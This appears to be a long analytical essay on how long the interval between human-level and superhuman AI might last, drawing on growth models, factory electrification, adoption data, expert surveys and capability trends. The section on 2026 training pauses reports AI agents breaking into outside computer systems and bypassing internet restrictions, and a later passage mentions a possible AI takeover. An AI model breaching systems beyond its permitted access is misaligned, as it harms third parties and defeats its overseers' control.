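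Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. An unlimited supply of software would reduce its term in the formula to zero and raise output to 1/0.98 times its current level, an increase of only 2 per cent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti used the same example. The next table shows what happens when AI does a larger share of the tasks and multiplies the amount of each by a thousand.

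| Share of tasks, by initial cost | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Jones concludes that AI must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate. In one version of the model, full automation leads to infinite income, but only after about two centuries.

History also shows that economies get past weak links when machines take over tasks that people had done. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, essentially all their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if the machines they already used had kept improving at the historical rate. The model therefore allows AI to remove weak links, and its effect on growth depends on how quickly it does so.

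The model's forecasts vary enormously with that speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports a projection that AI would make output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes the fastest scenario in the same research, in which annual economic growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

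AI could also redesign work so that it needs less of a slow task, for example by replacing some of the animal tests in drug research with computer simulations. If people still do a tenth of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, but a new method that halves the work they have to do raises that limit to twentyfold. Today's bottlenecks therefore need not be permanent, but redesigning work also takes time, especially when the new method has to pass slow physical tests.

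MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about averages does not rebut Jones's argument, because it concerns the rate of scientific discovery and his concerns economic growth. Progress in mathematics can raise the average rate of discovery while medicine stands still, but it cannot make up for a drug that a hospital lacks. Science could therefore make a century's progress in a decade while the economy grew far less than it normally would from that much progress.

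### What this means for the interval

AI companies could improve their models while hospitals and building sites changed very little, so only bottlenecks in AI research itself affect how long it takes to get from human-level to strongly superhuman AI.

If software alone is enough, the interval between human-level and strongly superhuman AI could be short. In the numerical example, effective compute doubles ten times in the first two years. If ten doublings are enough to cross that interval, it ends before the software surge does. In that case, More would be wrong about the first of Vinge's assumptions but could still be right that the world would change gradually.

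If the change takes 20 doublings, the interval lasts seven years, including three and a half years of much slower progress. During those slower years, AI could be only weakly superhuman. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little strategic thinking about scenarios in which "significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and industrial expansion".

Physical experiments could lengthen the interval further. If better ideas about intelligence require five rounds of year-long experiments, each building on the last, the interval is at least five years no matter how many artificial researchers take part. Nobody knows whether strong superhumanity needs such experiments or only tests that AI can run on a computer.

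The estimated 50 per cent chance that software progress keeps accelerating doesn't directly give the chance of a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Software might improve enough to reach superhuman AI even if progress slows from the start. If progress accelerates, software improvements might still run out too soon, and the remaining progress would then depend on chips and factories.

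## How adoption, regulation and pauses slow each surge

People and institutions, as well as chips and factories, could slow a surge in AI. Vinge assumed everything would change within weeks of superhuman intelligence appearing. Most of More's reasons for doubting this concerned the companies, customers, governments and opponents that such a mind would have to deal with.

### More's list of brakes

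In 1998 More argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone, because it would need funds and would have to work with people, companies and other machines. It would also have to make physical changes, which take time unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already exist. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up the processes around it slightly, but it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He gave the example of business computers, which companies had used for decades. Productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the few years before he wrote, as companies redesigned their work around the machines.

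More conceded that advances made purely by reasoning might face fewer limits. Much of AI research is reasoning and programming, so these limits could delay AI's effects for years without delaying the research.

His longer list in *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* includes slow adoption, organisational inertia, cognitive biases, sunk costs (money already spent on older equipment), activist opposition, and the costs that regulators impose. It also includes failure to achieve superintelligent AI at all, which would prevent a singularity rather than slow it. He did not estimate how much delay any of these would cause.

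His example of regulation was nuclear power in the United States. Regulation may explain part of its rising cost, but the complexity of reactors may too, and cost records alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

Max More returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, the first essay in his newsletter series. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that his old friend has become more cautious about the near future. He doubts that current language models will lead to superintelligence, and thinks adoption often follows a slow S-curve for regulatory and cultural reasons.

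### Forty years from the light bulb to the productivity surge

Electricity is the best-documented example of a powerful technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economist Paul David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power around that time, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

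The gains came after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured them by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent. Productivity growth then fell to about 2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1937, so this was a surge in More's sense, though it came after a long wait.

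The wait was long because owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through heavy shafts and belts. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Engineers could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners would scrap a serviceable factory, and most of the change came only with cheaper electricity and a wave of investment in new plants.

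Regulation helped the surge as well as hindering it. Electricity became cheaper partly because political changes let power companies largely escape the control of town governments and build regional networks under state regulation. Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices, and employers began to choose and keep workers more carefully.

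Once the surge arrived, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Over the decade, productivity rose 76 per cent in manufacturing as a whole but only 14 per cent in farming. One technology can therefore raise productivity in many industries at once, as in the single-takeoff model, while large parts of the economy still lag behind.

A latecomer can adopt a technology faster, as Britain did with electric power. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as much as American ones did. But growth in manufacturing productivity rose only from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think differences in schooling and management help to explain why British industry gained less than American industry.

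They also compared electricity with computers. By the late 1980s, computers had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through its factories at the start of the century, so it was too early to be disappointed that productivity had not surged. However, they warned that the comparison does not show that a surge must follow, or when it would.

### AI as a normal technology

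The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed recent case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He uses factory electrification as a precedent and expects a speed limit at every stage between the laboratory and the workplace.

The Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists these stages as AI methods, applications and adoption. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage can move quickly while the next one lags.

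Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this reasoning to AGI, arguing that its arrival will require more innovation and diffusion, which extra chips cannot speed up. This goes further than More's brakes, because slow adoption would then delay more capable AI as well as its effects. The argument is plausible for skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, which are among the skills AI research needs most, because a computer can check much of the work.

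Their early evidence included a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which quotes these figures, objects that the essay relies on selective comparisons and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. The second objection fits More's view, since he expected enormous change without a sudden break.

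Radiology is often cited to show that a capable AI tool does not necessarily transform a profession. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. The clinic adopted AI readily, so this is better evidence that AI did not replace radiologists than that adoption was slow.

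### Adoption and productivity in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, based on the same Census question, as reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in early 2031. If it follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100 per cent, it will reach 50 per cent in late 2029. This would be faster than factory electrification, but the AI measure is much easier to satisfy because it counts the firms using the technology rather than the share of work the technology does, which is how electrification was measured.

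Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with no clear effect on profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. Adoption also came before measurable gains in the early years of the dynamo, but we would see the same pattern if the tools were less useful than their buyers hoped.

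A study of software is more informative because it follows the work from one stage to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. A gap this large suggests that reorganising work matters even in programming, which is one of AI's strongest subjects and needs no new factories.

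### Replies to the argument from slow adoption

Vinge thought superhuman minds would not depend on existing organisations for long. In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that such minds would still have to deal with everyone else to get physical power. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. More had made an exception for a world in which advanced robots already existed, so he and Vinge disagreed mainly about how soon the machines could build robots and infrastructure. If a robot workforce takes about a year to double at first, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, the machines would take years rather than weeks to become independent.

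Vinge also doubted that sunk costs would matter as much as in the past. He expected new technologies to be so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in older ones. This describes software well, since a company can switch to a better model without replacing its buildings, but it does not describe power stations, hospitals or mines.

AI workers might also need less reorganisation than earlier machines did. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that uses the same email and software as an employee could take over an existing job, then help its employer plan a better way of working. New companies could organise around AI from the start, with no old equipment to write off. So far the software study provides only limited support for this argument, because much more code did not lead to many more finished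 products. But the study covers tools that people still direct, and AI that could do a whole job might remove some of the steps that limit those tools.

Slow adoption in places such as hospitals and law firms is also weak evidence that AI research will be slow, because researchers at AI companies can use a new model as soon as it exists.

### The training pauses of 2026

Unlike More's other brakes, a pause in training stops some of the research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in the summer of 2026, after discovering that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

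| Company | What it stopped | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ended 28 August | Unstated |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | By 25 September | Open-ended |

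The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the third from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India described the last pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

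A pause of a few weeks doesn't make the next improvement harder to find, so it is different from a surge trailing off. Even stopping all progress for two weeks would delay every later date by only two weeks, and the company might recover some of that time because chips would keep arriving during the pause. Pauses would have to be frequent to matter much. If a company stopped all progress for two weeks in every 13, a five-year interval would stretch to almost six years.

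OpenAI's September pause could have a larger effect because it covers tool use, which an AI needs to write code and run experiments. If agents do much of the research, stopping them interrupts the feedback that a single takeoff depends on, although one company's pause does not stop its competitors.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision keeps the model from the public, but it would delay further research only if OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the model either.

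Some industry leaders want a more lasting slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Having evaluators does not in itself slow development, though they might recommend a delay.

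Competition makes a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. US President Donald Trump also opposed holding the industry back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

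### Which brakes lengthen the interval

Most of the obstacles More lists slow the use of AI. Old equipment, cautious managers and rules for medical products could delay its benefits by decades, even if laboratories went from human-level to superhuman AI in a few years.

Slow adoption could still lengthen the interval by leaving AI companies short of money. They can spend investors' money for a while, but eventually need customers to pay for their computers. In Solomonoff's model, a smaller budget made the takeoff much longer. Adoption would matter even more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has to learn from experience in real workplaces.

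Regulation and opposition can slow the use of AI, the research that advances it, or both, depending on what they target. Rules about which decisions a hospital may leave to AI would mainly delay its use. Limits on new data centres or their power supply would also slow research that needs more hardware, and limits on training would slow research directly.

An agreed delay could lengthen the interval between human-level and superhuman AI even if the technology could advance quickly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to slow research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. If human-level AI arrived in, say, 2030 and governments enforced that delay, the interval would last ten years even if researchers could otherwise have built superintelligence in one. The dates would fit More's forecast, but they would not show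 that superhuman intelligence is hard to build.

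## Forecasts of the interval and the observations that would tell the models apart

Without an enforced delay, the length of the interval can only be forecast. Several forecasts exist, but they measure the interval between different milestones, and some that appear to forecast its length give only its start date.

### What AI researchers expect

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that, within two years of machines matching a typical person in most professions, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimate for within 30 years was 75 per cent.

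The answers varied widely by group. People from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise or host, gave median chances of 15 and 90 per cent. The 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave 5 and 50 per cent. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so the overall median of 75 per cent partly reflects the decision to survey them.

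Neither model predicts the pattern in these numbers. If the chance of superintelligence arriving were the same every year, a 75 per cent chance over 30 years would mean about 9 per cent over the first two, close to the 10 per cent that respondents gave. The same calculation gives 14 per cent for the conference group and 4.5 per cent for the most cited authors, also close to their answers. A believer in a single takeoff would put most of the probability in the first few years. The typical respondent seems to have thought that superintelligence was about as likely to arrive in year 20, if it had not arrived by then, as in year 1. But the average answer for two years was 19 per cent, almost double the median, so a minority must have thought a fast takeoff much more likely.

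Katja Grace has led four rounds of a larger survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of the first three. In 2023, about 280 of the 2,778 participants answered questions about what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Grace's stricter standard of machines that beat people at every task. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within 30.

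That later start should make a short interval more likely, but the two-year figure is the same as Müller and Bostrom's and the 30-year figure is lower. This is probably because Grace surveyed ordinary authors at leading AI conferences, very few of whom had a special interest in general AI.

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which surveyed AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047. The chance they gave of superhuman AI following within two years of HLMI stayed at 10 per cent, and the chance of it following within 30 years rose only from 50 to 60 per cent. Researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but the gap they expected between it and superhuman AI changed little.

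Respondents also thought technology could take off before AI was vastly superhuman. They may have reasoned that very cheap machine workers of roughly human quality would be enough to cause this. Their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20 per cent within two years of HLMI and 80 per cent within 30. More respondents expected the opposite order, with technology changing more slowly than AI.

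The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the 1,580 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. For machines being able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2098, 56 years later. In the 2023 round, the expected wait for HLMI was 17 years when people were asked for the year matching a given probability, and 34 years when they were asked for the probability by a given year. Answers about the interval are unlikely to be much less sensitive to wording.

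The survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth, so a survey with more company staff would probably have given higher odds of a short interval. Company staff see unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take those jobs.

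A few researchers think the interval has already begun. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent said that AGI already existed and 6 per cent said that superintelligence did. At least 16 per cent must therefore believe that human-level AI has arrived and superintelligence has not. The sample is small, but it shows how much people can disagree about when the interval starts, even when they have seen the same AI systems.

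### Forecasts from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

On the forecasting website Metaculus, a question by the user casens, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), asks for the time between a "weak" AGI, which only has to pass a short list of tests, and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025 and 33 in October 2025.

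The spread of the forecasts is more informative than the median. In July 2025, the forecasters as a group gave a 1 per cent chance that the interval would be less than a day and a 12 per cent chance that it would be more than 50 years. They gave a 25 per cent chance that it would be under eight months and a 25 per cent chance that it would be over ten years. This range covers both Vinge's hard takeoff and More's longest delays.

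A related Metaculus question, about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle, had a median forecast of 22 months in October 2025. An oracle only has to answer questions, so it makes sense that it would arrive sooner.

The site's forecasts do not fit together well, however. In October 2025, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding the forecast interval of 33 months puts superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before the median date for the first fully general AI system. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and more than 1,700 people forecast the dates while only 332 forecast the interval, but it would still be strange for superintelligent AI to arrive that long before general AI.

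The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts several milestones on the path from an "automated coder" to a superintelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI counts as an automated coder once a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group's forecasts have quickly moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer its automated researchers working alone to the world's best human research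 team working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. These are forecasts of when a runaway could start, so treating 2027 as the date of superintelligence assumes an interval of almost zero between the two.

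| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI matches a typical person in most professions | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | AI is vastly better than humans | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | Median 33 months |
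| Kurzweil | AI can do everything a human can (2029) | People merge with AI (2045) | 16 years |

Only the first two rows are similar enough to compare, and even they have different starting points. The Metaculus forecasters start from the lowest standard, which should lengthen the interval, yet they expect a much shorter one than the surveyed researchers do. This suggests that the two groups really disagree. Kurzweil's 16 years end with the merger of people and machines, not with the first superhuman AI.

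None of the four forecasts is exactly about strong superhumanity. A machine could greatly surpass everyone in most professions through speed alone, while thinking no better than a person. The wait for a qualitatively better mind could therefore be longer than any of these forecasts.

### One date or many

A single-takeoff forecast consists of a date for human-level AI and a short delay before superhuman AI. If AI research drives everything else, evidence that human-level AI will arrive sooner moves the later dates forward by about the same amount. The AI Futures model works largely this way, since it produces the dates for both automated coding and superintelligence.

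A forecaster who expects surges needs to estimate when each technology that superhuman AI requires will arrive, how likely each one is to stall, and how closely the arrival dates are linked. The links between the dates can matter more than the dates themselves.

Two forecasters might both give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2032. They might also agree that strong superhumanity requires three further advances, perhaps a better way of learning from experience, much more efficient chips and a new theory of intelligence, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 90 per cent chance within ten. But one expects a single takeoff, in which AI researchers produce all three advances together or none of them, while the other expects separate surges with unrelated dates.

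| Forecaster's view | Superhuman within 2 years | Superhuman within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The advances arrive together | 50% | 90% |
| The advances are independent | 12.5% | 73% |
| Independent, and each has a one-in-five chance of stalling | 6.4% | 37% |

The two forecasters would give the same date for human-level AI, and a survey would not reveal their disagreement even if it asked about each advance separately. Yet before accounting for stalls, one thinks superhuman AI within two years is four times as likely as the other does. If stalls are possible but lasting ones are rare, the gap between their forecasts narrows over time because most of the advances eventually arrive.

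The comparison reverses if any one of the advances is enough. Three independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success within two years, give an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the routes all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, any one of which would be enough. Separate surges therefore lengthen the interval only if superhuman AI needs several technologies together. More's argument that technologies advance at separate paces does not settle whether it does.

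Forecasts seldom separate these parts, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates two of them. It gives a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034, and a 50 per cent chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be shorter than ten years. It says the gap could be very short if AI becomes superintelligent at organising its own adoption, so the two parts are not independent. It also calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in its model, which leaves the length of the interval between human-level and superhuman AI almost entirely open.

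### Christiano's criterion

Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, which provides a quantitative test. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy last took 19 years to double, so it is far from either threshold.

The criterion separates gradual change from abrupt change, but it does not separate surges from a single takeoff. On Roodman's hyperbola, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the one-year doubling begins. On Kremer's steeper curve, the gap is two years. Both curves rise towards infinity, and both count as slow takeoffs. A jump to Hanson's next growth mode would not count as a slow takeoff if the transition took only a few months. A surge that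 raised growth to 15 per cent a year and then faded would never reach either threshold, so the criterion could not classify it.

The criterion would also give late warning, because AI could become superhuman inside a company before output changed much. Christiano now seems to expect something similar. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in a November 2026 interview that AI was on pace for very rapid progress and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. If he is right about the timing, nobody would see output double over four years before a takeover.

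### What to look for earlier

Measurements of AI can distinguish between the two models sooner than measurements of economic output can, if the AI measurements cover the right period. The models lead to different expectations about three things.

| Measurement | Single takeoff | Surges |
|---|---|---|
| Time AI takes to double its abilities | Keeps shrinking | Shrinks, then lengthens |
| Flat periods | Rare and short | Long ones between rises |
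| Other technologies | Speed up as soon as their slowest tests allow | Speed up and slow down at unrelated times |

Early data fit many different curves, so a single steep rise is not evidence against either model. A second change of pace, up or down, would help distinguish them.

### Task horizons and the shrinking doubling time

METR's time horizons appear to be good evidence for a runaway, because they have been doubling faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is only about a month of progress at the recent rate.

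But these periods overlap. Each later starting date leaves out more of the slow early years, so a single change of pace around the beginning of 2024 would produce the same falling sequence. A runaway would need doubling times to keep getting shorter after that change, and later estimates don't show this. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues settled on 4 to 4.5 months. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show a slowdown either.

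METR's measurements stop at 16 hours, the horizon that Claude Mythos Preview had reached by the spring of 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven more doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks in the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, before the end of 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, and possibly sooner in a runaway. METR would need much longer tasks to distinguish these cases, and these are slow and expensive to test on people.

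Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not be enough to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his own requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers.

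The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam also thinks the horizons are misleading, in his case because test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizons with OpenAI's figures for tasks its staff gave to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But if the gap between tests and real work keeps widening, shrinking doubling times on tests will be weak evidence of the abilities that a takeoff needs.

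### One step up, then steady growth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so it can still measure progress after models reach the top of any single test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. If the pace had risen by another 90 per cent after GPT-5, the gain over those 13 months would have been about 31 points instead of 17.

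So far, the index shows a single acceleration followed by more than two years of roughly steady growth. This fits the surge model. Something new in 2024, perhaps a better training method or more spending, could have started a surge, and growth in the middle of an S-curve is nearly constant. On a logistic curve, yearly gains stay within 16 per cent of their peak from 30 to 70 per cent of the ceiling. If AI is now in that range, the gains should soon start to shrink.

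A believer in a single takeoff can answer that people were still doing most of the research, so the feedback had hardly begun. Some newer evidence supports this. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace.

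The two explanations make different predictions for 2027. If METR is right, and the faster pace at Anthropic lasts and carries over to the best released models, Epoch's index should climb by about 28 points a year instead of 14. If a surge is near its midpoint, the yearly gain should stay at 14 points or less. This test is reasonable but imperfect. The index can show another change of pace, but its points are not units of intelligence, so steady gains could represent improvements that multiply, as with chess ratings.

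The models released after October do not settle the question. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and Google released Gemini Neon. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz writes that he found the new Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and that he kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. His experience illustrates why a plateau is hard to identify, since a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, but one user's opinion of one model is not evidence of a plateau.

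A real plateau would have to last longer than the gaps between releases. If horizons double every four months, a flat year means three missing doublings, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Deliberate pauses, such as OpenAI's in September 2026, could also flatten the record, so an observer would need to know whether companies were still trying to improve their models before concluding that a surge had ended.

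### Whether the acceleration is spreading

AI has progressed in mathematics far faster than researchers expected. Participants in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to reach an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30 per cent chance.

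In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By his account, Anthropic then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds up, the survey's date was wrong by more than 20 years. That mistake would be specific to mathematics, though. Over almost the same period, the length of real research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

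A week later, Mowshowitz described joint statements in which the US government and several large technology companies responded to recent advances in cryptography by urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption. Cryptography is closely related to mathematics, and researchers in both fields can test an idea without waiting for an experiment. Both models predict rapid progress in these fields in the early years.

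Drug development would be a better test, but its long trials could hide any acceleration until the 2030s. Chip manufacture should respond sooner. The single-takeoff model would gain support if the costs of unrelated products, such as transistors and solar modules, all began to fall faster within a few years of each other, as soon as their slowest tests allowed. More's objection about a common pace would gain support if some costs were still not falling faster long after those tests could have finished.

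### How much warning to expect

In a single takeoff, nearly all the warning comes before human-level AI. The signs would be faster progress inside AI companies and machines doing more of the AI research. Once machines could do all of that research, governments might have months before superhuman AI, and much of what happened then would be on the companies' private computers.

Surges would leave more time after human-level AI than a single takeoff would, but the warning signs would be harder to interpret. Different abilities would arrive in different years, so there would be no agreed date when the interval began. A long flat period could persuade people that the danger had passed shortly before chips or factories set off the next surge.

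A planner who wrongly expects a long interval risks more than one who wrongly expects a short one. Suppose an important safeguard takes two years to build, and work begins on the day human-level AI arrives. In the example of the two forecasters, the probability that it comes too late is 50 per cent if the advances arrive together and 12.5 per cent if they are independent. A planner who gives the two views equal weight faces a 31 per cent chance of being late, most of it from the possibility of a single takeoff. If the interval lasts ten years, starting early adds little expense beyond maintaining the safeguard.

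This is a reason to arrange early whatever can't be arranged in a few months, such as secure computers, outside inspection of unreleased models and a legal power to stop a training run. Help for displaced workers and new rules for testing drugs can come in stages, because the need for them depends on how fast each part of the economy changes. Mowshowitz similarly rejects any plan that would take too long if the crucial events came in 2027, and any plan that would fail if they came later.

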